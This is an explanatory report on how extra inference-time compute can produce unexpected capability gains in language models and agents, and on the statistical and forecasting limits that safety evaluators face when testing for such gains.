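# Unexpected capability gains from inference-time compute and how developers test for them

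## Training compute, inference compute and unexpected gains

Training compute is the computation a developer uses to make an AI model, and inference compute is the computation the model uses when it works on a task. Until about 2024, developers improved large language models mainly by increasing training compute. They have since increased inference compute as well, and a model that fails a task with a small amount of inference compute will often succeed with more. This complicates safety testing, because a test result describes what a model can do with the amount of inference compute the tester used, and someone else may later use more.

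### Making a model and running it

Developers train a model in stages. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the model learns from billions or trillions of examples. Post-training then refines the model with methods such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training procedure rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, most of it spent before any customer uses the system.

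Inference costs money each time a model answers a question. That cost used to be tiny. In his slides for Stanford CS224R (2026), Noam Brown puts a ChatGPT query without reasoning at under one cent. Ord writes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that a developer who improves a model by letting it compute more per question pays for that compute at every use, so having more customers doesn't spread the cost. In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025), Ord compares the choice between training and inference to staffing, where an employer can get better work by paying for more years of training or by allowing more time for each job. Models with more training compute still reach higher scores at any inference budget, according to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

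Evaluators usually measure inference compute in tokens. A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, and a token budget is the largest number of tokens that a model may use on one attempt at a task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts everything the model reads, everything it writes and the reasoning it produces. Other evaluators cap only the output, or the number of steps, or the elapsed time. Tokens read and tokens written can also have different prices. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a price of $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million tokens written for that model. Because a large model does more computation per token than a small one, token counts are better for comparing two budgets for one model than for comparing two models.

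### Ways to spend more on a task

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let the model reason for longer. Before it answers, a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, where it can break up the problem, catch a mistake or change its approach. This can take much more time. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, needed 70 hours to test OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, on 400 puzzles, compared with 30 minutes for the older GPT-4o.

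An agent is a model with software, called a scaffold (some authors write "harness"), that lets it act. It spends tokens on turns. In each turn it runs a command or calls another tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. Long jobs exceed the amount of text that a model can take in at once, so the scaffold has to manage the model's memory. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), had the model replace its older turns with a summary whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens. This let a single attempt run to a total of between 5 million and 30 million tokens.

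Another way to use inference compute is to let the model attempt a task several times. On SRE-Bench, a set of tasks in which a model must work out the logic of a program without its source code, OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. The higher figure counts a task as solved if any of the four attempts succeeds, so it shows how useful the model is to someone who can tell which attempts succeeded.

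When a model generates several answers to a problem and the correct one isn't obvious, a checker has to choose among them. The simplest checker is a vote, which picks the most common answer. A stronger one scores each candidate. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, reports results for both on the AIME, a contest for top American high school mathematics students. With one answer per problem, o1 averaged 74%. A vote among 64 answers raised that to 83%, and ranking 1,000 answers with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. According to a lecture by Brown, recorded in Liu's *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, samples from one model tend to repeat the same mistakes, and voting cannot help when the most common answer is wrong. In the lecture's example, voting stopped improving results before 100 samples.

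The same announcement gives a clearer example from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. OpenAI entered a version of o1 with further training in programming. Under contest rules, which allowed 50 submissions for each of six problems, the model scored 213 points when a selection procedure chose which programs to submit. Random selection would have averaged 156 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the same trained model scored 362, above the gold medal threshold. It needed no selection procedure in that case because the contest's grader checked the submissions.

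Finally, several agents can share the work. *Agents running in parallel get there faster*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, presents this as a further direction for scaling after training data, training compute and inference compute, although the agents' work is itself inference. All these methods follow two patterns, which real systems combine. Serial scaling uses the compute for one longer attempt, in which later steps build on earlier ones, so the user waits longer. Parallel scaling uses it for many separate attempts at once, which shortens the wait but may duplicate errors.

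### OpenAI's chart for o1

Designers of game-playing programs had long known that programs play better when they compute more before each move. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, ran its neural network thousands of times per search and played far better than the network did alone. For language models, the public turning point was a pair of graphs in OpenAI's September 2024 announcement of o1. Both show o1's accuracy on the AIME, with one answer per problem. The left graph plots it against training compute, and the right graph plots it against "test-time compute", another name for inference compute. In both graphs, the points rise close to a straight line.

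Both horizontal axes are logarithmic, which changes what a straight line means. On an ordinary axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts added. On a logarithmic axis they stand for equal multiplications. Take an invented model that solves 20% of problems with 10,000 tokens each, and gains 30 percentage points every time the budget grows tenfold:

| Tokens written per problem | Problems solved | Cost per problem at $50 per million tokens | Position on an ordinary 10 cm axis | Position on a logarithmic 10 cm axis |
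|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20% | $0.50 | 0.1 cm | 0 cm |
| 100,000 | 50% | $5 | 1 cm | 5 cm |
| 1,000,000 | 80% | $50 | 10 cm | 10 cm |

The score is 20 + 30 × log₁₀(tokens ÷ 10,000), so it rises by about nine points each time the tokens double. The three data points form a straight line on a logarithmic axis, but on an ordinary axis they form a curve that rises steeply and then flattens. The first 30 points of improvement cost an extra $4.50 per problem, and the next 30 cost an extra $45. The line can't continue forever because scores can't exceed 100%, so over a wide enough range it bends into an S.

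This example uses the slope that Ord reads off the real chart, where a hundredfold increase in inference compute took o1 from roughly 20% to 80%. The training graph is half as steep. A hundredfold increase in training compute took accuracy from about 33% to 66%, so a rise from 20% to 80% would need about 10,000 times the compute. The training graph covers only the reinforcement learning stage. OpenAI equates "train-time compute" with reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* defends this reading by arguing that an axis of total compute would imply many versions of o1 with badly incomplete pre-training.

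The well-known chart is narrow evidence because it covers one model and one examination, and OpenAI drew it after the results were in. The original horizontal axes had no numbers, though a version that OpenAI published in 2025 has relative ones. Forethought also observes that sampling repeatedly and keeping the best answer gives similar-looking lines on other benchmarks, so the straightness alone does not show how efficiently o1 used its compute. The chart did establish that average accuracy could vary in a regular way with inference compute, but an average of 50% does not show which half of the problems the model will solve.

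### The vocabulary of testing

Developers and outside evaluators often report a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon depends on the token budget as well as the model. AISI's *More compute, more capability* uses a stricter threshold of 80% success and reports that one recent model's horizon on cyber tasks rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million.

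Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to get a model to perform as well as it can, through better prompts, better tools or a larger budget. Weak elicitation produces a low score that looks the same as a weak model's. McFadyen and colleagues kept their methods simple and general, so they present their results as a lower bound on what such methods can elicit.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI judged that Astra met the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Expert testers had found that the model, without its production safeguards, could use previously unknown flaws to run code of its choosing inside hardened web browsers.

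A system card is the report a developer publishes on a model's tests and safeguards when it releases the model. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and amended it six days later, adding among other things that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. OpenAI had to address inference compute in the card for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, because it also sells GPT-5.5 Pro, the same underlying model with parallel scaling switched on. It generally treated GPT-5.5's safety results as strong proxies for Pro's, and tested Pro separately where it judged that the setting could materially change the risk. Whether that judgement is right in a given case depends on how the model's score changes with inference compute.

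### Three senses of "unexpected"

People may call a gain from inference compute unexpected because nobody predicted the average score. AISI and the security firm Irregular found an example in cybersecurity. Evaluators had long capped their agents' budgets on the tacit assumption that more would change little. This was a fair assumption for older models, which soon lost track of their work. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* then reported that models released around November 2025 made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than the usual ones. Such surprises are part of the debate over emergent capabilities, which are abilities that appear only at larger scale and that nobody predicted from smaller-scale results.

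A gain can also be unexpected even when the average success rate rises predictably. In the same AISI experiments, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, a trend as regular as the one in the o1 chart. Yet the models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A forecaster who knew the trend up to 10 million tokens might have estimated how much the success rate would rise, but could not have told from the trend which tasks the models would newly solve. This matters a great deal to a safety team if one of those tasks is dangerous, though it hardly matters to a company buying a coding assistant.

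In the remaining sense, a gain is unexpected because the model already had the ability, but nobody had paid for a test large enough to show it. AISI has a simulated network attack, The Last Ones, that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model that AISI tested could complete it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have correctly recorded a failure at that budget, but the result would have been misleading about what the model could do.

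One event can be unexpected in all three ways, but the remedies differ. Better theory helps predict average performance. A worrying task needs its own test, regardless of average performance. If an ability might appear only with more inference compute than anyone has used, evaluators can only use more compute or find a sound way to extrapolate from smaller runs. They also can't assume that more compute would turn every failure into a success. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), another essay by Ord, notes that many techniques reach a plateau, and that a model of GPT-4's level might not benefit from most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference compute.

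The most troubling abilities for safety are those that appear only at a level of spending nobody has tested, because a tester has to cover many tasks and repeat each one, while a user with one target can put the whole budget into it. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and under $60 for the most expensive, so its testing was expensive because of the number of runs. Forethought anticipated early in 2025 that the first threat might come from somebody who scales inference by a very large factor for a small number of important tasks.

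Longer tasks widen the gap. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A billion input tokens cost $10,000 at Astra's list price, before any special rate for cached text, so a few hundred test runs of that length would cost millions of dollars. A criminal group or a government might want just one successful run. Prices also fall over time, so many people may be able to afford a run while the model is still in use, even if only a rich user could afford it when the model came out.

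## What scaling laws predict about particular abilities

Testers who cannot do every long run need a way to predict what the missing runs would show. Developers already predict the results of expensive training runs with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to smaller models. These formulas predict a model's average error very well, but they are much less useful to a safety team that wants to know whether the next model will be able to do a particular thing.

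### Average error and its floor

During pre-training, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. A model that gives the right token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69 on that token, and one that gives it 90% has a loss of 0.11. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses a scaling law of this form:

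L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here C is training compute, and a, b and c are constants that the developer fits to small models. Because b is negative, the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the loss that remains however good the model gets, because no model can predict text perfectly. If b were −0.05, ten times the compute would reduce the loss above c by about 11%.

Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss using a scaling law fitted to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. The actual loss, measured on a set of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data, was very close to the prediction.

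A scaling law predicts the average loss over a whole body of text, so it doesn't show how the loss varies across different kinds of content. Suppose one token in a million depends on some rare skill, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0. The average loss falls by only 0.000005, whether the skill is worthless or dangerous, and no developer would notice the change.

### Sudden rises in benchmark scores

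The debate about emergent capabilities began with test scores that did not improve smoothly as the loss did. Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of published cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) and plotted the scores against training compute in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. In most of the tests, the prompt contained a few solved examples and a new question for the model to answer.

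One test combined three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, and then their scores jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs. Scores for Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at about 10²³ FLOPs, five times as much, so a forecast based on the GPT-3 results would have been wrong about LaMDA. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models from three families did no better than guessing at around 10²² FLOPs or below, and far better at 3 to 5 × 10²³.

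Experts could also misread why a model failed. The largest GPT-3 model scored at chance on Word in Context, a benchmark of word meanings, with one example in its prompt. GPT-3's developers suspected its architecture or training objective and proposed a different design. Google's PaLM later did better than chance with the same general design as GPT-3 and about eight times the compute.

Wei and colleagues saw that scoring might be part of the explanation. On six of the tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer was already improving in small models whose scores were still flat, but they could not use this to predict where the scores would start to rise.

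### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps in ability come from all-or-nothing scoring. In their simple model, the loss per token falls as a power of model size, and the chance of getting one token right is e to the power of minus the loss. If an answer counts only when all n tokens are right, the score is roughly that chance raised to the power n. This assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which they admit is not strictly true.

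Take an invented family of models and a task whose answers are 20 tokens long. The loss on this task falls to a third of its previous value each time training compute grows tenfold:

| Training compute | Loss per token | Chance that one token is right | Average wrong tokens out of 20 | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 41% | 11.9 | 0.000002% |
| 10 | 0.300 | 74% | 5.2 | 0.25% |
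| 100 | 0.100 | 90% | 1.9 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.033 | 97% | 0.7 | 51% |
| 10,000 | 0.011 | 99% | 0.2 | 80% |

Single-token accuracy rises smoothly, with a smaller gain at each step. The exact-match score is near zero for the first two models, then jumps to 14% for the third and 51% for the fourth. On a 100-question test, the second model has a 78% chance of getting none right, so its developer would probably see zeros for both models and conclude that scaling had no effect. On a 10,000-question test, the same model would get about 25 right. A developer who had tracked the loss on this task could have predicted the jump from the first two rows.

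Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps in ability depend on how answers are scored, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they rescored the same answers by the number of tokens to change, add or delete to correct each one, the jumps became smooth curves. When they instead kept exact-match scoring and added many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. They also produced artificial jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a suitable cutoff for success.

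Their claim covered only some of the reported abilities, and they did not rule out real emergence. It is also less reassuring for safety than the word "mirage" suggests. An attack program with two wrong tokens may not run at all, so if the harm requires a perfect answer, the danger does arrive suddenly. Partial-credit scoring helps by giving earlier warning. In the table, the number of wrong tokens falls by more than half while the exact-match score still looks like zero. But this scoring requires a correct answer to compare with, and none exists for an attack that hasn't been devised yet.

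### Jumps that remain under softer scoring

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same data and plotted their scores on 12 datasets against training loss. Models with equal loss got about equal scores, whatever their size. On eight datasets, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, and two versions of a set of math word problems), every model did no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2.

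On the two exams, Du's team still found the threshold when they replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct answer. They also found it with the Brier score, a measure of squared error that Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make jumps in LaMDA's results disappear. Du's team argued that a smooth Brier curve can be misleading because a model can improve its score without learning any answers. On a question with four options, a model that gives each a 25% chance scores 0.75, where lower is better. A model that is confidently wrong scores above 0.75 and can improve to 0.75 just by becoming less confident.

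An ability can appear suddenly even if loss falls smoothly and predictably with model size, provided the ability appears only below a certain loss. A developer who knew that threshold could calculate the size at which the ability would appear. But Du and colleagues found their thresholds by training models past them, and the figure of 2.2 applies only to their training data and their way of dividing text into tokens.

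*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that chance also affects whether a model gains an ability. It compared models trained on addition from different random starting points. The models fell into separate clusters even under a continuous score, the loss on the worst token of each answer. The average over such models can rise smoothly as more of them end up in the successful cluster, even though each model either has the ability or lacks it.

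In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) observed abilities appearing suddenly during the training of the public Pythia models. They studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts per size. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, though at different times, while some of the smaller models never did. In each of four tasks, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two saved versions of the model, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The answer was a single token, so multiplying probabilities across several tokens cannot explain the jump.

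The researchers also traced the jump to attention heads, the components of a transformer (the usual design for language models) that select which earlier tokens to use. The jump came when several heads learned the right selection pattern for the task. When the researchers copied the patterns of 16 heads into the version saved just before the jump, most of the ability appeared there too. The result shows that some jumps are real changes in the model, but these models are tiny and the tasks are simple, so it does not show how often large models gain complex skills this way.

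### Attempts to predict an ability in advance

In the best-known early forecast, OpenAI predicted before GPT-4 finished training how often it would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. It based the prediction on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The average negative logarithm of the success rate fell as a power of compute, much as the loss does. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty, and its predictions were accurate for most groups, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

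The forecast left out the 15 hardest problems. The method needs a success rate for each problem from several smaller models. Those models must solve the problem at least occasionally, so the method cannot forecast an ability that they all lack. OpenAI also described a case where simple extrapolation failed. On Hindsight Neglect, a task about judging whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, earlier models got worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

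*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) tests a way to forecast abilities that small models do not yet show. The researchers gave small models extra training on examples of a task (finetuning). The models then rose above chance at a higher loss than they would have without it, and more examples raised that loss further. The researchers fitted a curve to this shift and extrapolated it to the few examples that fit in an ordinary prompt. Using versions of a model with 3 billion parameters, they predicted the loss at which models with 7 and 13 billion parameters would start to succeed, and were within 0.1 of the correct value on all four benchmarks.

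Snell and colleagues could predict an ability only shortly before it appeared, at about a quarter of the compute it needed on MMLU and a set of word problems, and about half on two other benchmarks. The increase in compute from GPT-3 to PaLM was larger, at eightfold. They also predicted that Meta's LLaMA 2 family would start to succeed on a hard programming benchmark at about 325 billion parameters, but could not check this because its largest model had 70 billion. The method requires a named task and examples of how to do it, and they warned that it might work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. Like Du's team, they saw jumps on MMLU and another benchmark even with a continuous score.

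Part of the difficulty comes from the format of the tests. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They traced each step in calculating a score, starting with the probability a model gives the correct answer among all possible text. On one science benchmark, this probability correlated closely with training compute for about 90% of the questions. The share fell to 40% once they compared the correct answer's probability with those of the listed alternatives.

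Multiple-choice performance is hard to predict because a forecaster would have to predict the probability a model gives each wrong option, as well as the correct one. A model that gives the correct option a 40% chance gets the question right if it gives each of three wrong options 20%, but wrong if it gives one of them 60%. Averaging over many questions does not cancel out these fluctuations in the wrong options' probabilities, and using the Brier score did not fix the problem.

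*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had found predictable scaling. Only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat before a steep rise. Small changes in method also affected the results. A benchmark of everyday reasoning scaled irregularly in one research group's set-up but followed a clean scaling law in another's. Lourie and colleagues think better techniques may overcome some of this, but for now they advise checking that a law holds for the task at hand before relying on it. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) tries one such technique, replacing the fixed formula with a forecaster that learns from richer information than compute or loss alone.

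The most precise recent forecasts use measurements of a model's internals. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random starting points, so a scaling law would give all 30 the same prediction. Howe instead tracked when each model formed an attention head that attends to the previous token, a building block of the ability to continue a repeated pattern. The order in which the models formed this head predicted almost perfectly the order in which they gained the ability (rank correlation 0.977), and the head typically appeared 15% of the training run earlier. But in an artificial language where the head was useful for another reason, this method gave a false alarm in all ten runs in which Howe had blocked the ability. A stricter rule that also used knowledge of the mechanism gave no false alarms. This is strong evidence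 for small models and for abilities whose parts researchers already understand, but nobody has such an account of how a model learns to attack a computer network.

Forecasts of broad averages are more reliable than forecasts of particular abilities. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared training compute with time horizons in two model families, estimating many of the horizons from other benchmarks. A single slope fitted the data well across about four orders of magnitude, though the line flattened somewhat at the top. They estimate that ten times the training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. A developer could use this estimate to plan for models that handle longer jobs, but not to predict which jobs those will be.

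### From training to inference

Trends in inference compute also predict how many tasks a model will solve without predicting which ones. This is true even though the o1 chart and AISI's cyber results plot scores directly, so a forecaster does not have to convert loss into a score. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks with a million tokens each, and a well-established trend correctly predicts that it will solve 60 with ten million. The ten additional tasks could be any of about 10 billion combinations of the 50 that remain, all consistent with the trend. The model might also gain fifteen tasks and lose five.

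Some of these outcomes are much more likely than others. A tester can guess that the model will solve shorter tasks first, or look for tasks that it nearly solved. But this requires information about individual tasks, such as a separate performance curve for each one, which the overall slope does not contain. The slope for one benchmark also does not predict performance on a task outside it, even one that looks similar.

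Test conditions can also change much faster than training does. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a security benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. A scaling law based on training compute would have predicted no change, because that compute was the same.

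This weakens a common safety plan, in which developers watch for an easier "precursor" ability and strengthen their safeguards when it appears. The plan assumes that the dangerous ability comes noticeably later. Barnett and Thiergart point out that better ways of using an existing model could improve both abilities at once. A larger token budget could do the same, and then the developer would get no warning before the dangerous ability appeared.

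### What developers know and outsiders do not

Outsiders have less information than developers for making these forecasts. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size, training compute or data, citing competition and safety. Its scaling charts showed compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers could see that the forecasts had succeeded but could not reproduce them. Forecasts like those of Snell and Howe require versions of a model saved during training, so academic studies rely on model families for which these were released, such as Pythia. A developer has these versions of its own models, along with smaller models trained with the same recipe and a record of which problems each one solved.

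For inference, one of the most useful private figures is how much compute per task the developer used in training. In reinforcement learning, the developer sets how many tokens the model may spend on each attempt. Suppose an outside evaluator sees scores still rising at 50 million tokens. The evaluator cannot work out the training limit from the scores alone, but needs it to interpret them. If the model was trained on attempts of up to one million tokens, the curve is evidence of compute extrapolation, meaning that the model keeps improving at budgets far beyond those used in training. If it was trained at 50 million, the same curve shows only that it can use a budget it was trained on, and gives less reason to expect further gains at 500 million.

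In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart argue that forecasters need to track changes in data, architecture and training methods as well as total compute, and that this may be feasible if the law requires developers to report them honestly. Predictions remain uncertain even with private information. Barnett and Thiergart quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said in 2023 that predicting a model's abilities before training was "like a fun guessing game". Forecasters could earn trust through a record of successful predictions, but Barnett and Thiergart found no such record in 2024, and warned that there might not be many generations of models left to build one before the models became dangerous.

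## How smooth scaling can produce sudden success

A model can go from almost always failing a task to almost always completing it without changing abruptly itself. This can happen when the model makes many more attempts, or when the task has many steps and the model gets slightly better at each one.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model has a probability p of completing a task in one attempt. It fails one attempt with probability 1 − p, so it fails k independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Researchers use the name pass@k for the chance that at least one of the k attempts succeeds:

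pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 0.001 probability of success on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 1% with 10 attempts, 10% with 100, 63% with 1,000 and 99% with 5,000. A tester who makes 10 attempts will almost certainly see only failures, even though a user who makes 5,000 will almost certainly get a success.

If independent attempts each have a small chance p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds reaches 63% at about 1/p attempts, and reaching 90% takes about 22 times as many attempts as reaching 10%. So p determines where the jump comes, but hardly affects its width on a logarithmic axis. A task with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt goes from near-certain failure to near-certain success over the same two or three powers of ten as a task with a one-in-a-thousand chance, but needs a thousand times as many attempts.

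A run of failures is therefore weaker evidence that a model can't do a task than it seems. If a model fails 100 attempts, p, its chance of success on each attempt, could still be about 3%, because a model with that p would fail all 100 about 5% of the time. Testers need even more failures to rule out success when a user can make many attempts. Suppose a tester wants to be 95% confident that someone making 1,000 attempts has less than a 10% chance of success. With no other evidence, the tester would need to see about 28,000 failures in a row.

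The formula assumes that p stays the same and that one attempt doesn't affect the next. This is accurate when each attempt starts afresh from the same prompt. It is less accurate for an attack on a live network, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders and make later attempts harder. An agent that keeps notes on its failures may do better on later attempts. Imperfect checkers also lower the success rate a user gets in practice.

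More attempts don't help if p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is zero. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 answers per programming-contest problem from each of several small models. One of Google's Gemma models solved 0.02% of the problems on a first attempt and 7.1% within 10,000. The Pythia models solved none, which the researchers attribute to having less code in their training data. However, 10,000 failures can't show whether p is zero or one in a million. In principle, a model that gives every possible text some probability would eventually produce a correct program, but that could take more attempts than anyone can afford to run.

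### Chains of steps

Many tasks fail if any one of their steps fails. The arithmetic is the same as for an answer in which every token must be right: a model that completes each step with probability q, and cannot recover from an error, completes a task of t steps with probability qᵗ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the length of task that the model completes with a chosen probability s:

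length = ln(s) ÷ ln(q)

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | about 7 steps |
| 97% | 5% | about 23 steps |
| 99% | 37% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | about 690 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | about 6,900 steps |

Someone who tested only single steps would see accuracy rise from 97% to 99.9% and might think that progress was nearly over. On the 100-step task, the same improvement raises the success rate from about 5% to about 90%. Each tenfold cut in the error rate lets the model handle tasks about ten times as long, so scores on a benchmark of short tasks can approach 100% while that length is growing fastest.

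Developers can raise the accuracy of each step through training, or by using inference compute to check steps and retry the ones that fail. Suppose a model gets 97% of steps right, can check each step perfectly, and can retry once. A step now goes wrong only if both tries fail, which happens 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.09% of the time. Accuracy per step rises to 99.91%, and success on a 100-step task rises from 5% to 91%. The model makes only about three extra tries, so most of the extra compute goes to the 100 checks.

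Checking only the finished work would take far more compute to get the same result. An attempt at the whole task succeeds 5% of the time, so a 91% chance of at least one success takes about 50 attempts, or up to 5,000 steps. A scaffold that catches errors early can therefore improve results as much as a large increase in compute. The gain is limited by the share of errors the check catches. If it catches only 70%, one retry raises the accuracy of each step to about 99%, and success on the whole task to 38%. Unlimited retries would add less than two percentage points, because most of the remaining failures come from errors that the check missed.

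Sinha and colleagues also tested how models handle long chains. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best open model tested fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

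The accuracy of each step also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer mistakes. Even with a perfect record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text was partly responsible. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more mistakes, which suggests that a model is more likely to make new errors when the record contains its earlier ones. Larger models had the same weakness.

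Models that reasoned before answering did not, and they also managed far longer chains. When asked for many steps in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without reasoning, while R1, a reasoning model built on it, completed more than 100 and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100. R1 also had additional training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra tokens, but it shows how far a model can move along the table without learning any new facts about the task.

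### A half-life for agents

Real tasks seldom come divided into equal steps, but a similar calculation works with time. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, tested agents on 170 tasks in software, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and recorded how long people took to do them. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where a minute means a minute of human working time. The agent then has a half-life h, equal to its 50% time horizon, and it completes a task of length t with this probability:

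success = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 0.4% of eight-hour tasks. If its half-life then doubles three times, its success rate on eight-hour tasks rises from 0.4% to 6%, then 25%, then 50%. Even if the half-life grows at a steady rate, most of the improvement on a given task comes within a few doublings.

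Inference compute can lengthen the half-life too. AISI saw one model's 80% horizon rise from 40 minutes to four hours. If the failure rate is constant, that rise would increase the model's success rate on an eight-hour task from 7% to 64%.

According to Ord, the model also predicts that an agent will succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, 90% of the time on tasks a seventh as long, and 99% of the time on tasks a seventieth as long. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, roughly agree. Its half-life, or 50% horizon, was 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR estimated 15.

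Ord withdrew the assumption of a constant failure rate in February 2026, after a new analysis of METR's data. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, adopts a curve with a second number, k, that describes how the failure rate changes during a task (this k has nothing to do with the number of attempts in pass@k):

success = 2^(−(t/h)ᵏ)

This is the half-life model when k is 1. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. The estimated k was below 1 for every AI model in the data, and mostly around 0.6. For people it was about 0.37.

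The choice matters mainly for tasks much shorter or longer than the half-life. For an agent with a half-life of one hour, changing k from 1 to 0.6 raises predicted success on an eight-hour task from 0.4% to 9%. It also cuts the 99% horizon, the length of task that the agent completes 99% of the time, from 52 seconds to about three. Another curve that fits METR's data about equally well gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as this one. Ord therefore regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain.

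Even if k is really below 1 for the whole set of tasks, it may not describe what happens within any one of them. Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of ten hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of ten minutes, and that the failure rate within each task is constant. The agent completes 47% of one-hour tasks, almost all of them easy ones, and 35% of five-hour tasks. Someone who extrapolated from the one-hour result using a single constant failure rate would have predicted 2% at five hours. They might conclude from the higher figure that agents become more reliable as they work, when in fact the five-hour successes are on easy tasks.

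Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the problem is general. Any curve of this type with k below 1 could come from tasks that each have a constant or even rising failure rate, if the tasks differ enough in difficulty. More data of the same kind would not show whether the failure rate falls within individual tasks.

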